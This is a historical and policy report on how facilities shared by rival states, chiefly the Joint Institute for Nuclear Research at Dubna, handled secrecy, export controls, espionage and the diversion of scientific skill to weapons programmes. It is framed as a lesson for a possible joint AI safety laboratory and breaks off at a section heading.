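# How scientific facilities shared by rival states handled secrecy and the flow of knowledge

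## Shared facilities, secrets and the ways knowledge moves

A shared facility is an institute, laboratory or project in which staff from rival states work together under agreed rules. Few have existed. In 1956 the Soviet Union and its allies founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, north of Moscow. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, has brought together researchers from East and West since the early 1970s. In 1975 an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit during the Apollo-Soyuz flight. ITER is a fusion reactor under construction in southern France, and its seven members include the United States, Russia and China. SESAME, in Jordan, is a light source (a machine that produces intense X-rays for research) whose members have included Israel, Iran and the Palestinian Authority.

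The governments behind these ventures had to decide how their scientists could work beside a rival's without giving away state secrets. Any AI safety laboratory staffed jointly by rival states would face the same problem. Its secrets would include the weights of frontier AI models, the learned numbers that make up the most capable general models. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

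The description "facilities shared by rival states" fits some of these cases better than others. Dubna's founders were allies, and some of them, most notably China and the Soviet Union, became rivals only later. Apollo-Soyuz was a project with a launch date and no laboratory of its own. ITER's members make most of the reactor's parts at home and ship them to France. IIASA fits best because it brought Cold War rivals under one roof from the start, but it did no secret research. Lessons from one case therefore need some adjustment before they apply to another.

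### Why rivals share, and why security services object

Money is the most obvious reason to share a facility. The Office of Technology Assessment's *International Partnerships in Large Science Projects* (1995), a study for the US Congress, lists expected construction costs of 8 to 10 billion dollars for ITER and 38 billion for the space station. It also names the lack of foreign partners as one of the main reasons the United States cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator priced at 8 to 11 billion.

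Competition for prestige also encouraged rival states to cooperate. In *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World*, Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto trace how two Soviet accelerator laboratories, an American one and a Western European one came to exchange staff and equipment. Governments paid for ever larger machines to show that they led the field, then looked for foreign partners to help them stay ahead. Détente, the easing of tension between the blocs in the 1970s, added a political motive, since leaders could point to joint projects as visible signs of better relations.

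Scientific exchange also gave each side a chance to observe the other. Cold War governments wanted to know which sciences the enemy was advancing in, as the historian Ronald Doel told Yale Scientific. At a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva in 1955, Soviet and American researchers compared notes on reactors fairly openly for the first time since the war. Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* treats the meeting as both scientific exchange and intelligence gathering. A panel under Lloyd Berkner had recommended this mixture in a classified appendix to a 1950 report for the State Department, urging that qualified scientists collect intelligence informally through open discussion at congresses and in international unions. The approach seems to have worked. *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues,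 1982) noted that American participants in scientific exchanges had supplied significant reporting on Soviet military technology. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* now makes a similar argument, defending open channels to China partly because they offer a view of Chinese capabilities.

Security services object to shared facilities because the rival sees the same things their own side does. Some objections extend to items with only indirect military uses. In 1947 Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners of the US Atomic Energy Commission, opposed sending small quantities of radioactive isotopes to researchers abroad. Nobody could have built a bomb from them. According to Krige, Strauss argued that isotopes help metallurgy and petroleum chemistry, which in turn help a country wage war. The other four commissioners disagreed, and the shipments went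 ahead.

By 1982 the worry had shifted to visitors. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) came from a panel that examined whether open science was arming the Soviet Union. Exchange programmes with the Eastern bloc and China had multiplied during the 1970s, the National Academies observed, and fears of abuse had grown with them. Deutch and colleagues, six panel members with the highest security clearance, read the secret evidence and ranked the abuses they found by severity:

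1. A visitor studied things outside the agreed field.
2. A visitor could not account for much of the time, or spent it in the library on unrelated subjects.
3. A visitor tried to get round the limits on travel.
4. A visitor broke the law outright, for instance by trying to get into secure containers.

An interagency committee, COMEX, screened such visits in advance. It formally reviewed only about 7 per cent of the programmes that came before it and judged that about a third of those posed significant problems. In those cases, officials usually changed the itinerary or the programme and let the visit go ahead.

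### Permitted flow, diversion and leak

Arguments about shared facilities often go wrong because people use the word "leakage" for three different events. To distinguish them, suppose two rival states study heat-resistant ceramics together in a shared laboratory.

Permitted flow is knowledge that passes between rivals in ways the facility's rules are meant to allow. For example, a visiting chemist notes down the furnace temperatures at the weekly seminar and takes them home, as the agreement allows.

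Diversion happens when someone gains knowledge with permission and later uses it for military or other unwelcome purposes. For example, a chemist might be allowed to learn the temperatures used in a process at a shared facility, then use the same temperatures three years later to make nose cones for missiles.

A leak is knowledge that reaches a rival against its owner's rules. For example, a chemist's colleague might slip into a closed wing and photograph the drawing of a radar window.

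Locks and guards help prevent leaks but not diversion, because nobody has broken a rule when the knowledge is transferred. Diversion is possible wherever knowledge is dual-use, meaning useful for both civilian and military purposes, and such knowledge can come from unlikely subjects. Early Soviet work on the vibration of sapphire crystals served gyroscopes for cruise missiles, and physicists later wanted sapphire for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. A government that fears diversion has to act before the transfer, when it chooses the subject and the people.

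### Papers, drawings, machines and people

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* explains that people can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, and so store and copy it. Papers, drawings and computer programs all contain this kind of knowledge. American weapons designers rely on programs that simulate a nuclear explosion, and between 10 and 30 per cent of US nuclear tests were done to check those programs rather than to test a particular weapon design. A visitor who copied one of these programs would take away the results of a great deal of testing, while a visitor who only had an account on the computer could run calculations for as long as the account lasted.

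Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down and that people learn by working beside others. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2000) provides the clearest example, an attempt to repeat a Moscow measurement of the "quality factor", or Q, of sapphire crystals. Q is higher the more slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy. For some twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values up to 400 million at room temperature. Laboratories in the United States, Australia and Britain could not get above about 50 million, and some Western physicists began to doubt the Russians.

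In the summer of 1998 members of a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value. The Moscow physicist left a crystal behind, but in three weeks of work with twenty different suspensions the Glasgow team got no further than 20 million, and the crystal turned out to be a poor one. He returned in 1999 with another, and after a further week the group measured more than 100 million, the first such result in the West. What the Glasgow physicists learned from him was partly patience, since he would go on changing the set-up by tiny amounts for days after they would have accepted the number and stopped. He also hung the crystal on a much shorter thread and saved time by making trial runs in a poorer vacuum. A diagram in the Russians' published work showed the short thread, but a reader could easily have taken it for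 a rough sketch.

Collins reports that an American-grown sample gave a similar result, which suggests that the secret did not lie in special Russian crystals. One of the Glasgow team then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, so the skill had moved with people. Collins distinguishes several reasons why papers fail to convey such skill. The expert may be hiding a trick, or may not know which details the learner lacks. Some things can only be shown in person, and some habits matter without either party noticing them.

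The history of nuclear weapons supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, recalls that Soviet designers had documents on the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs but still had to reinvent the working practices behind it. That took four years, but they were building a whole nuclear industry in the same period, so the delay does not measure how much the missing skill slowed them. Dennis also cites the Livermore laboratory in California, which opened in 1952 with full access to the papers of Los Alamos, the older American weapons laboratory. Its first two tests failed, but its designers were also trying new materials and unfamiliar designs, which would have been risky for anyone. Dennis concludes only that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer,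 but will not necessarily stop.

Hardware is hard to classify because whether shipping a component gives away know-how depends on whether the recipient wants to use it or build another. The new owners of the crystal left in Glasgow learned almost nothing from it alone. But a finished machine can make skill unnecessary. Copying DNA by the polymerase chain reaction once took a technician with "golden hands", as Dennis puts it, and now any laboratory can buy an instrument that does it.

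People at shared facilities work side by side for months, which is about the best way to pass on what documents leave out. The 1982 National Academies panel was generally relaxed about open science, but it singled out as a concern the know-how that foreigners gain through long participation in research projects.

### When a conversation counts as an export

Export control is national law that requires a licence before listed goods, software or know-how go to foreigners. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates most dual-use items. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, as it stood in August 2026, counts releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export. This "deemed export" can occur through conversation or by letting someone inspect equipment that reveals how it works. US citizens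 and permanent residents are exempt. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a national laboratory in California, adds hands-on training to the ways a release can occur. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* explains the rule on the grounds that working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information.

Under US law, an American engineer who explains a controlled process to a Chinese colleague in Chicago has exported it to China. If the process has lawfully reached a laboratory in neutral Austria and someone there shows it to the same colleague, the US Bureau of Industry and Security treats that as a re-export to China, with exceptions for some authorised employers. Whether either disclosure needs a licence depends on the technology and the country.

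Export-control rules do not cover published information, or the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish and are free to publish. This large exemption gives a shared facility a strong reason to publish everything. But it applies to what the research produces, so controlled know-how that a member brings in to start the work stays controlled. If the researchers agree to withhold a result on security grounds, that result loses the exemption. A facility that keeps some findings confidential as a precaution may therefore find that its own staff need licences to discuss them.

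### Four questions for every case

Four questions bring out how the facilities differ:

- Who picked the staff?
- What subject did the founders choose?
- What did each side wall off, and who enforced it?
- What reached the other side?

Staff usually arrive on secondment, meaning that they work at the shared facility but remain attached to a home institution, which often pays their salary. This gives the home state a large say in who comes. Deutch and colleagues reported that Soviet-bloc intelligence services screened most of the scholars their governments nominated for exchanges, and that some of those scholars had intelligence tasks. They also found that information flowed more evenly when both sides sent senior scientists. A facility has more control over who joins its staff if it can refuse nominees or recruit people directly.

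The 1982 panel offered a test that is still useful for choosing a subject. It wanted no restrictions on university research unless the technology met four conditions together: it was developing fast, with a short path from basic science to application; it had direct military uses, or was dual-use and involved production techniques; its transfer would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit; and no source existed outside the United States and equally careful friendly countries. Most of the physics at an accelerator clearly does not meet all four conditions, though some of the engineering might.

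Walling off means keeping sensitive people, places, documents or equipment out of reach of the other side's staff. Who enforces the boundary matters as much as where it is drawn. The panel thought universities lacked the means to track how people and information moved, and Deutch and colleagues complained that reports on visitors often came late or never.

### What counts as evidence of a leak

The question of what reached the other side is the hardest to answer, and every kind of evidence for it has a characteristic weakness.

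In a declassified assessment, Deutch and colleagues, who had seen the secret files, concluded that universities and open scientific contact accounted for a very small part of a serious loss of American military technology. They acknowledged that intelligence agencies had concentrated on bigger channels, such as espionage and illegal trade, and that tying a loss to a particular Soviet weapon would have been very difficult in any case. But COMEX had watched visitors from Communist countries since the mid-1950s, so the finding is better supported for visitors than for published papers.

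Prosecutions show that a government had a case and was willing to air it in public. Expulsions show less, because a government can expel people without presenting any evidence. Neither is likely to reveal diversion, which may break no law, but people's later careers can. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for URENCO, a European uranium-enrichment company, and Pakistan appears to have gained its knowledge of enrichment through that job, though Dennis attributes this to news reports. Such a career shows that someone had the opportunity and later used the skill, but it rarely shows which piece of knowledge was decisive.

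The lack of a known spying scandal at a facility is weak evidence that no spying happened there, as wartime Los Alamos shows. Until 1995 the public knew of two Soviet spies there, Fuchs and David Greenglass. That year the US government released Soviet cables it had deciphered, which revealed a third, Theodore Hall. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, then identified a fourth, an army technician named Oscar Seborer. The FBI had known of Seborer since 1955 from an informant close to the leadership of the American Communist Party, but by then he had moved to the Soviet bloc, and publicity might have exposed the informant. The evidence was in a few dozen pages among tens of thousands. Seborer may not have mattered much, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The story of Oscar Seborer* still ranks Fuchs as by far the most damaging of the wartime spies. But Los Alamos was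 one of the most closely guarded sites in the world, and its fourth known spy was not publicly identified for more than seventy years.

Reports and suspicions of spying can also be wrong. Memoirs by Soviet intelligence officers in the early 1990s described a Los Alamos spy codenamed Perseus, whom Klehr and Haynes regard as an invention to protect Hall. Deutch and colleagues noticed that some intelligence officers became suspicious when a Soviet visitor spent too long in the library, although most American researchers would have been suspect by the same standard. A lack of reported spying at a facility is some evidence that none took place if a competent intelligence service watched it for years and later opened its files, but very little evidence if nobody was watching or the files remain closed.

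## Dubna, 1956 to 1991: a secret laboratory opened to allied states

The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) grew out of a secret part of the Soviet atomic project. In 1946 the Soviet government ordered a particle accelerator, a machine that drives protons or other particles to very high speeds so that physicists can study what happens when they hit a target. It started work in 1949 in a forest about a hundred kilometres north of Moscow. By 1955 it could give protons an energy of 680 million electronvolts (the unit physicists use for the energy of particles). Nearby, engineers were finishing a second accelerator, the synchrophasotron, with a planned energy of 10,000 million electronvolts, more than any existing machine could reach.

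### How the laboratory came into the open

After Stalin's death in 1953, Soviet nuclear physicists used the standing they had won with the bomb to press for contact with foreign colleagues. *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain* (Da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov, 2024) describes how Soviet delegates to the 1955 Geneva conference on atomic energy heard about CERN, the particle physics laboratory that Western European states were building in Switzerland, and proposed that their own government build a similar laboratory. The delegates also asked informally about joining CERN, but it had stopped admitting new members for at least two years, and nothing came of the request.

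In November 1955 Boris Vannikov, a deputy minister in the ministry that ran the Soviet weapons programme, proposed an "Eastern" institute. Hof and colleagues found his reasons in the party archives. Vannikov believed that the United States had arranged the founding of CERN and would use its results without being a member. He also doubted that paying for CERN's machines would guarantee Communist countries access to them in the event of "possible complications". Hosting the laboratory removed this risk for the Soviet Union, but the other members still depended on a foreign host for access.

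The party's Central Committee approved the plan in January 1956 and authorised the new institute to take over formerly secret military facilities at Dubna. It invited twelve countries, and ten sent delegations to Moscow on 20 March. India and Yugoslavia did not attend. The next day, as JINR recounts, the delegates toured both accelerator laboratories, which would have been unthinkable two years earlier. They signed the founding agreement on 26 March and dropped the word "Eastern" from the institute's name that evening. North Vietnam joined that September.

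The Soviet Union gave up few military secrets by opening Dubna to its allies, because physicists at CERN and in the United States were working on similar machines and the collisions at Dubna had no direct use in a weapon. It gained prestige and influence. Hof and colleagues describe the institute as a showcase of socialism that brought allied scientists together and strengthened Soviet dominance over them. *Soviet Nuclear Technoscience* (Guth, Gestwa and colleagues, 2019) summarises a similar argument by the historian Roman Khandozhko, who calls Dubna an "international oasis" that helped keep the Eastern bloc close to Moscow.

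### What the founders agreed

JINR's *Agreement on the Establishment of a Joint Institute for Nuclear Research* is seven pages long and deals mostly with property, money and votes. The Soviet government handed over both laboratories with their equipment and buildings, and would get everything back if the institute closed. The members planned to add a theory laboratory, a neutron laboratory with a research reactor, and another accelerator for heavier particles.

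The member states elected the director for three years and two deputies for two years, by majority vote. Each state could appoint up to three scientists to a Scientific Council, which approved the research plans, and one representative to a finance committee. The Soviet Union paid 47.25 per cent of the costs, China 20 per cent, and North Korea, Albania and Mongolia 0.05 per cent each. The founders agreed that a country's payments must not affect its part in the research or the administration, so on paper Mongolia had the same rights to take part as China.

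The agreement mentions peaceful use only in its preamble, where the governments express their wish to use atomic energy "for the benefit of all mankind". None of its ten articles forbids members to apply what their scientists learned to weapons. The agreement also has no rules on secrecy, access to results, or how many people each country could send. The members left further details to a charter, which they adopted on 23 September 1956, according to *JINR (Joint Institute for Nuclear Research)* by Bulgaria's nuclear regulator, BNRA. The version of the charter in JINR (1999) restricts the use of results to peaceful purposes. Such a rule is hard to enforce when results are published and scientists keep the skills they learned. The institute had no way of checking what a physicist worked on after he went home.

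### Who ran the institute and who came

The first director was Dmitry Blokhintsev, a Soviet theorist and Communist Party member who held the post until 1965. He had previously run a secret laboratory at Obninsk, south of Moscow, where his staff built the first nuclear power station. His two deputies were Marian Danysz from Poland and Václav Votruba from Czechoslovakia. Foreigners had real influence in the institute's leadership and research groups, but Soviet scientists were in charge of the machines and headed all five of the laboratories that existed or were being set up by the end of 1957.

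By the end of 1957, 104 foreign specialists had come to Dubna, some with their families, according to *Institute Dubna* (2025), a history in the institute's newspaper *Dubna. Science. Commonwealth. Progress*. At the founding conference, Blokhintsev had counted about 300 Soviet scientists and engineers in the two original laboratories, so within two years roughly one foreign specialist had come for every three of them.

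Most of the foreigners were effectively on secondment, and their governments expected them back with new skills. North Vietnam had no nuclear physicists to send, so it picked Nguyen Dinh Tu, a 27-year-old hydraulic engineer. He told Blokhintsev that he was new to the subject but that the party had said it had to be done. Two and a half years later he was a co-author of a scientific discovery. Albania, by contrast, participated so little that Blokhintsev wrote "Albania -273°C", or absolute zero, in his work journal.

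The founding agreement did not explicitly give the director the power to refuse a government's nominee. The Soviet authorities could tolerate this risk in 1956 because every member was an ally with a Communist government.

### What stayed closed

Soviet planners protected their weapons work mainly by keeping it away from Dubna. *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* (Bukharin, 2004) describes ten closed cities that contained the nuclear weapons facilities and appeared on no map. In the early years, generals from the security services held key management posts at nuclear institutes and factories. Dubna, by contrast, became an ordinary town that was shown on maps and open to foreign visitors and researchers.

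Secrecy about the wider nuclear programme continued for decades. Guth and colleagues note that in the mid-1970s the Soviet censors' handbook still banned almost every unauthorised mention of nuclear technology. Nobody could refer in public to the weapons ministry, which dealt with the outside world through the State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy. Cruise-missile designers worked across the Volga from Dubna, much closer than the closed cities. The institute's links with Russian arms makers have since brought sanctions on it.

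But Soviet staff moved between open and secret work. Georgy Flerov, who headed Dubna's laboratory of nuclear reactions, kept a part-time job in Moscow, where he and his team used an accelerator at the institute led by Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project. People from Obninsk developed the research reactor for Dubna's neutron laboratory. They all had to remember what they could discuss and with whom. Fences could not keep a foreign colleague from asking the right question and perhaps learning something from a slip or an awkward silence.

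Heinz Pose, a German physicist who had worked in the Soviet atomic project, moved to one of the Dubna laboratories in 1955. According to his son, whose memoirs the institute's newspaper quotes, the laboratory was already open but Pose's presence there was still secret. He could not attend meetings of experts, and his hosts hid him even from visiting Germans. He later sat on JINR's Scientific Council and travelled to London for the institute.

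The Soviet Union also kept its next big accelerator out of the joint institute. In 1958 the Central Committee approved a larger, nationally controlled machine near Serpukhov, south of Moscow. It reached a world-record 76 billion electronvolts in 1967. Secrecy was probably not the reason for keeping it national, because French and CERN physicists soon worked there under separate agreements. By running the machine itself, the Soviet government could decide, without giving ten allies a vote, whom to admit and what to ask for in return.

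### Western visitors and instruments

Blokhintsev hoped to revive the easy friendships that European physicists had before the war. He invited some of the world's most famous theorists, including Richard Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann, to spend two or three months at Dubna. Only Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian-born American who later directed CERN, replied, and he declined.

The French were more willing. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a Communist and a Nobel laureate in chemistry, was one of the first foreigners to work at Dubna, while the site was still secret and under military control. In February 1956 his wife Irène, also a Nobel laureate, asked to send someone from her Paris laboratory to the accelerator. The Soviet authorities agreed at once, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences paid her employee for the year he or she spent there. Hof and colleagues point out that this French scientist arrived before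 staff from most of the member states.

Regular exchanges with CERN began in July 1960, when three Dubna physicists went to Geneva for six months. Two CERN researchers went to Dubna in 1961. Later visitors worked on theory, data handling and detectors that record particle tracks. Both sides permitted these exchanges of knowledge, and the Soviet side wanted them for what its physicists could learn. When the Soviet Academy asked to join the international physics union in 1956, a senior party official had argued that such ties gave Soviet physicists "broad information about achievements of foreign science".

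Exchanges with the United States developed more slowly. Both superpowers insisted that each side get knowledge or access of about equal worth, and they haggled over matching specialists and equipment. Western export controls also covered some of the hardware. CERN once obtained a licence for a shipment to Dubna by satisfying the Swiss authorities that components from other countries made up only a small part of its value. Most of the value came from CERN's own assembly and development work, so the argument would not have reassured anyone worried about the know-how that work had added.

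The institute also gave people with secret knowledge a reason to travel. Heinz Barwich, an East German physicist, had won a Stalin Prize for helping the Soviet Union enrich uranium. He became a vice-director of JINR in the early 1960s and defected to the West in 1964, during a trip to Geneva. Records published by the National Security Archive include an American naval intelligence report of a dinner conversation with him, and suggest that US intelligence may have targeted him for defection. His most valuable secrets would have come from his earlier work on enrichment rather than from Dubna, but his post there brought him within reach of a Western embassy.

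### Wang Ganchang, Zhou Guangzhao and the Chinese bomb

China was JINR's second-largest contributor, and it went from ally to rival within a few years. Its government began sending scientists there in 1956 to build up particle physics at home. The most senior was Wang Ganchang, then 48, who had a doctorate from Berlin and had been deputy director of China's leading physics institute since 1952. At Dubna he led a group that worked with bubble chambers, vessels of liquid in which passing particles leave trails of tiny bubbles that a camera records.

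JINR's *Remembering Founders* (2022) describes Wang's work. He helped to build a propane-filled chamber for the synchrophasotron. His group examined more than 40,000 photographs and in 1959 found the antisigma-minus hyperon, a short-lived antimatter particle. It was one of the best-known discoveries of Dubna's early years. Wang also served as the institute's vice-director. He left on 22 December 1960, returned to Beijing and joined China's atomic bomb project. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

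Zhou Guangzhao, a younger theorist, worked at Dubna from 1957. His best-known research there was on the partially conserved axial current, a relation between the weak nuclear force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity, and the strong force, which holds nuclei together. In 1961 he too went home to work on the bomb. Chinese designers were then stuck because their calculations kept producing a different figure from the one Soviet advisers had given them. Zhou used thermodynamics to show that the Soviet figure could not be right, and the designers went on with their own.

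Liu, Wang and Zhemchugov (2021), in *Chinese Scientists in Dubna (1956-1965)*, conclude that the institute turned its Chinese scientists into "a new force in China's nuclear industry" and helped the country's nuclear weapons programme as well as its work on particle physics and accelerators. After the Chinese and Soviet governments fell out, political tension made work at Dubna harder for the Chinese, and China left the institute in 1965.

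The Soviet Union was also helping China directly, and much of that help was more closely related to weapons than anything at Dubna, so this is a less clear case of diversion than it appears.

### What the Soviet Union gave China directly

Su and Tian (2021), in *Soviet Aid and the Construction of the Lanzhou Cyclotron*, used Chinese archives to reconstruct part of this aid. It rested on three agreements between the two governments:

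| Date | What the Soviet Union promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 1955 | A research reactor and a 1.2-metre cyclotron (a small circular accelerator) | The cyclotron was ready in Beijing in 1958 and played an important part in developing the bomb |
| August 1956 | Help with a nuclear industry and laboratories, including a 1.5-metre cyclotron | China finished the cyclotron at Lanzhou in 1963 and used it in research on the hydrogen bomb |
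| October 1957 | Help with nuclear weapons | The Soviet Union broke off this help as relations worsened |

The Lanzhou cyclotron shows how the direct channel worked. The Soviet side supplied the design, the most important components and advice during construction, under a contract first estimated at 8.7 million roubles. China had hoped to make more of the equipment itself but repeatedly asked the Soviet suppliers to take over making parts that needed high precision. Nine Soviet experts, all engineers or technicians, arrived between September 1959 and March 1960. Their specialities included vacuum systems and magnetic measurements.

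These engineers taught the Chinese builders things they could not have learned from the drawings alone. On an earlier inspection visit, an engineer named Gusev noticed that a crack in the protective wall ran through to a corridor where technicians might be exposed to radiation, and he told the builders how to fill it. He also warned that the base of the heavy magnets might sink and tilt the equipment. When Chinese staff disagreed with the Soviet experts, the project's leaders nearly always told the staff to follow the experts' advice.

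After the two governments fell out, Moscow ordered its engineers to leave and take the technical data with them. Su and Tian found that most of the engineers put their professional duty to the project first. The Chinese finished the machine using technical material the Soviet experts had left behind. If that material included papers Moscow had told the engineers to remove, it was a leak from a bilateral project rather than from the shared institute.

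### What can be credited to Dubna

The two projects studied physics at very different energies. Neutrons from nuclear fission typically carry about two million electronvolts, and those from the main fusion reaction in a hydrogen bomb carry about 14 million. The Lanzhou machine, which could accelerate one kind of particle to 24 million electronvolts, worked in a range that matters to weapons designers. Dubna's accelerators ran at 680 million and 10,000 million electronvolts, and discovering an antimatter particle at those energies does not help anyone design a bomb.

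Some of Dubna's other plans were more clearly dual-use. At the founding conference, Blokhintsev proposed a "hot" laboratory beside the research reactor, with equipment for handling radioactive material remotely. Chemists need similar remote-handling skills to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. However, the neutron laboratory had no building in 1957 and perhaps ten staff by the end of that year, so Wang and the other early arrivals had little chance to learn from it, though Chinese scientists who stayed until the 1960s had more.

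Wang was already a nuclear physicist when he arrived at Dubna, and had held a doctorate for more than twenty years. Other leading Chinese nuclear scientists had trained in Britain and come home around 1949. In the weapons programme, Wang directed experiments with the conventional explosives that compress a bomb's core, and his bubble chambers were of no direct use for this work.

Dubna gave its Chinese members practice in research. Wang led an international team on one of the largest machines in the world, and younger colleagues learned to plan experiments, analyse huge sets of data and argue with first-rate theorists. The institute also gave them a way into Western science, and managed to send one Chinese professor, Hu Ning, to a physics conference in Venice although China and Italy had no diplomatic relations. Zhou took home no secret number for the bomb, but he had spent several years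 at Dubna testing his judgement against that of very good physicists, and when he worked on the bomb he trusted it enough to overrule a Soviet judgement.

This experience became more valuable after Moscow recalled its specialists from China in the summer of 1960, when China most needed capable scientists. Wang and Zhou joined the bomb project within about a year of the recall. China also remained a member of JINR for five more years, so its physicists could still learn there after the direct aid ended.

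Dubna therefore probably helped China build the bomb by strengthening some of the people who worked on it, but its effect cannot be separated from that of the rest of their education. The reactor, the cyclotrons and the early weapons advice all came through the direct agreements. China would have had these, and Wang, even if it had never joined JINR.

In 1957 Soviet leaders would hardly have seen this as a loss, since they had just agreed to help China with nuclear weapons. They came to regret it only when the alliance failed, and by then they could not take back the training they had given to a country that was now a rival.

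### North Korea

North Korea was also a founding member, and its scientists trained at Dubna. It had far fewer experienced physicists than China in 1956, so the training may have mattered more to it. It contributed 0.05 per cent of the budget and could nominate people to work beside some of the best nuclear scientists in the Communist world.

North Korea also received Soviet nuclear aid outside Dubna. In 1959 the two governments signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. The Soviet Union then supplied a research reactor, which began operating in 1965, for a new centre at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang. Soviet universities and technical institutes also trained North Korean specialists. If a specialist studied in Moscow and worked at Dubna before moving to Yongbyon, it would be impossible to tell from that career alone where the decisive skills were learned.

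The later weapons programme is even harder to trace back to the joint institute. North Korea got its plutonium from a different reactor at Yongbyon, which its own engineers based on an early British design and started in 1986. By the time of its first nuclear test in 2006, half a century after JINR was founded, the programme had drawn on several sources of foreign technology and decades of work at home. Particle physics at Dubna would have helped little with running that reactor or separating its plutonium, though experience with radioactive materials and neutron measurements could have been useful.

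The evidence that Dubna helped a bomb program is weaker for North Korea than for China. Two prominent members of the institute are known to have moved almost directly into China's bomb project. For North Korea, the evidence shows mainly that its scientists had an opportunity to learn. JINR did not treat the connection as a reason to end the country's membership during the Cold War, and still listed North Korea among its sixteen member states in 2024.

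## Dubna since 1991: the dispute over links to Russian weapons makers

JINR survived the end of the Soviet Union as an international organisation, but it became more dependent on its host. The Soviet share of the costs was just under half in 1956. By 2023 Russia was paying over 80 per cent of a budget of about 200 million dollars, and 93 per cent of the roughly 5,000 staff were Russian citizens. These figures come from *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe* (2026) by Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian-born particle physicist at the French research agency CNRS who also publishes as Berger-Hryn'ova. She argues that JINR has helped Russia make the missiles it fires at Ukraine.

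### The missile makers across the river

JINR stands on the right bank of the Volga. Raduga, a bureau that designs cruise missiles, and the Dubna Machine-Building Plant, which makes them, are on the left bank. The factory site is older than the institute. It was set up in the late 1930s to produce seaplane bombers and switched to cruise missiles in the early 1950s. In Soviet times the authorities presented the factory as a leading maker of baby strollers, and it did make 4.5 million of them. Its products now include the Kh-101, the type of air-launched missile that hit a children's hospital in Kyiv in July 2024.

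In the late 1980s and early 1990s the town's large employers lost almost all their orders. The managers of JINR, Raduga, the missile factory and several other firms formed a joint board with the city administration to coordinate spending on the town. The board later added the local university and a special economic zone for technology companies. It has working groups on housing, recruitment and other matters, and in 2021 JINR, Raduga and a company from the zone launched a joint plan to build homes. The board gave the heads of a physics institute and a missile bureau a regular reason to meet, but it is not evidence of joint weapons work, because any large employers in a town of 74,000 people might form one.

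### What Hryn'ova found in public documents

Hryn'ova's main source was JINR's annual research plan, which lists the partners in each of the institute's projects and has been online since 2007. She also used news from JINR and local companies, a JINR brochure for business partners, and a history of the town co-written by its first mayor. She then looked up the partners in OpenSanctions, a database that combines governments' sanctions lists. Of JINR's 212 Russian partners, at least 80 were under sanctions somewhere. Ukraine had listed 71 of them, the United States 35 and the European Union 20, so the total depends heavily on Ukraine's judgement.

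The best-documented link is training. Dubna's university opened in the 1990s on the initiative of JINR's directors, and dozens of JINR staff have taught there. Its programmes prepare people for local employers, including the weapons makers. From 1999 to 2015, JINR scientists also taught a course on the electronics of physics facilities at the Dubna campus of a Moscow engineering institute. The course's stated purpose was to train specialists for JINR and Raduga. In 2023 the university started a two-year programme to train 30 engineers a year for a Kronstadt Group drone factory in the town.

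The number of graduates who went to arms makers is less clear. Hryn'ova cites a 2009 presentation by a JINR scientist as showing that 10 per cent of the university's graduates joined Raduga and over 30 per cent joined military firms of all kinds. But *La recherche scientifique comme arme dans la guerre hybride*, her slides for a talk in May 2026 (Berger-Hryn'ova 2026), lists the same numbers under the statement that more than 30 per cent of graduates in Dubna work in high technology, and includes JINR itself among the employers. The listed shares add up to 69 per cent, so they may be shares of the graduates working in high technology, not of all graduates. In that case, Raduga hired closer to 3 per cent of all graduates than 10.

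JINR and the missile makers also shared equipment. The 2012 research plan lists the missile factory as a participant in a JINR project that provides computing and network support to organisations in the town, and the 2016 plan lists Raduga as a participant in the same project. Berger-Hryn'ova's slides describe both firms as former participants. JINR in turn used Raduga's test stands. In 2014 it reported testing parts of a trigger system, the electronics that decide which particle collisions to record, at CERN and at Raduga. A military representative supervised the tests at Raduga.

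JINR has also worked with companies to turn its research into products. Hryn'ova picks out several partners with military or security connections:

| Partner | Joint work with JINR | Military or security connection |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen Technology Center | A helicopter drone powered by hydrogen fuel cells | Belongs to AFK Sistema, which owned Kronstadt until it announced a sale in 2022 |
| BRS | A detector that withstands high radiation | Affiliated with the state arms conglomerate Rostec |
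| Technomash | A method of finding hidden defects in Proton-M rocket engines with neutrons | Belongs to the state space corporation; the method could also serve military rockets |
| REATREK-Filter | Membranes for water filters | Markets portable filters to soldiers |
| FSB, Russia's security service | DVIN, a company that makes detectors for explosives and drugs | Co-founded DVIN with JINR in 2008 |

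The drone is the most clearly dual-use of these five projects, since its fuel cell gives off little heat and lets it stay in the air longer. None of them produces parts for cruise missiles.

### Did JINR help Russia build missiles?

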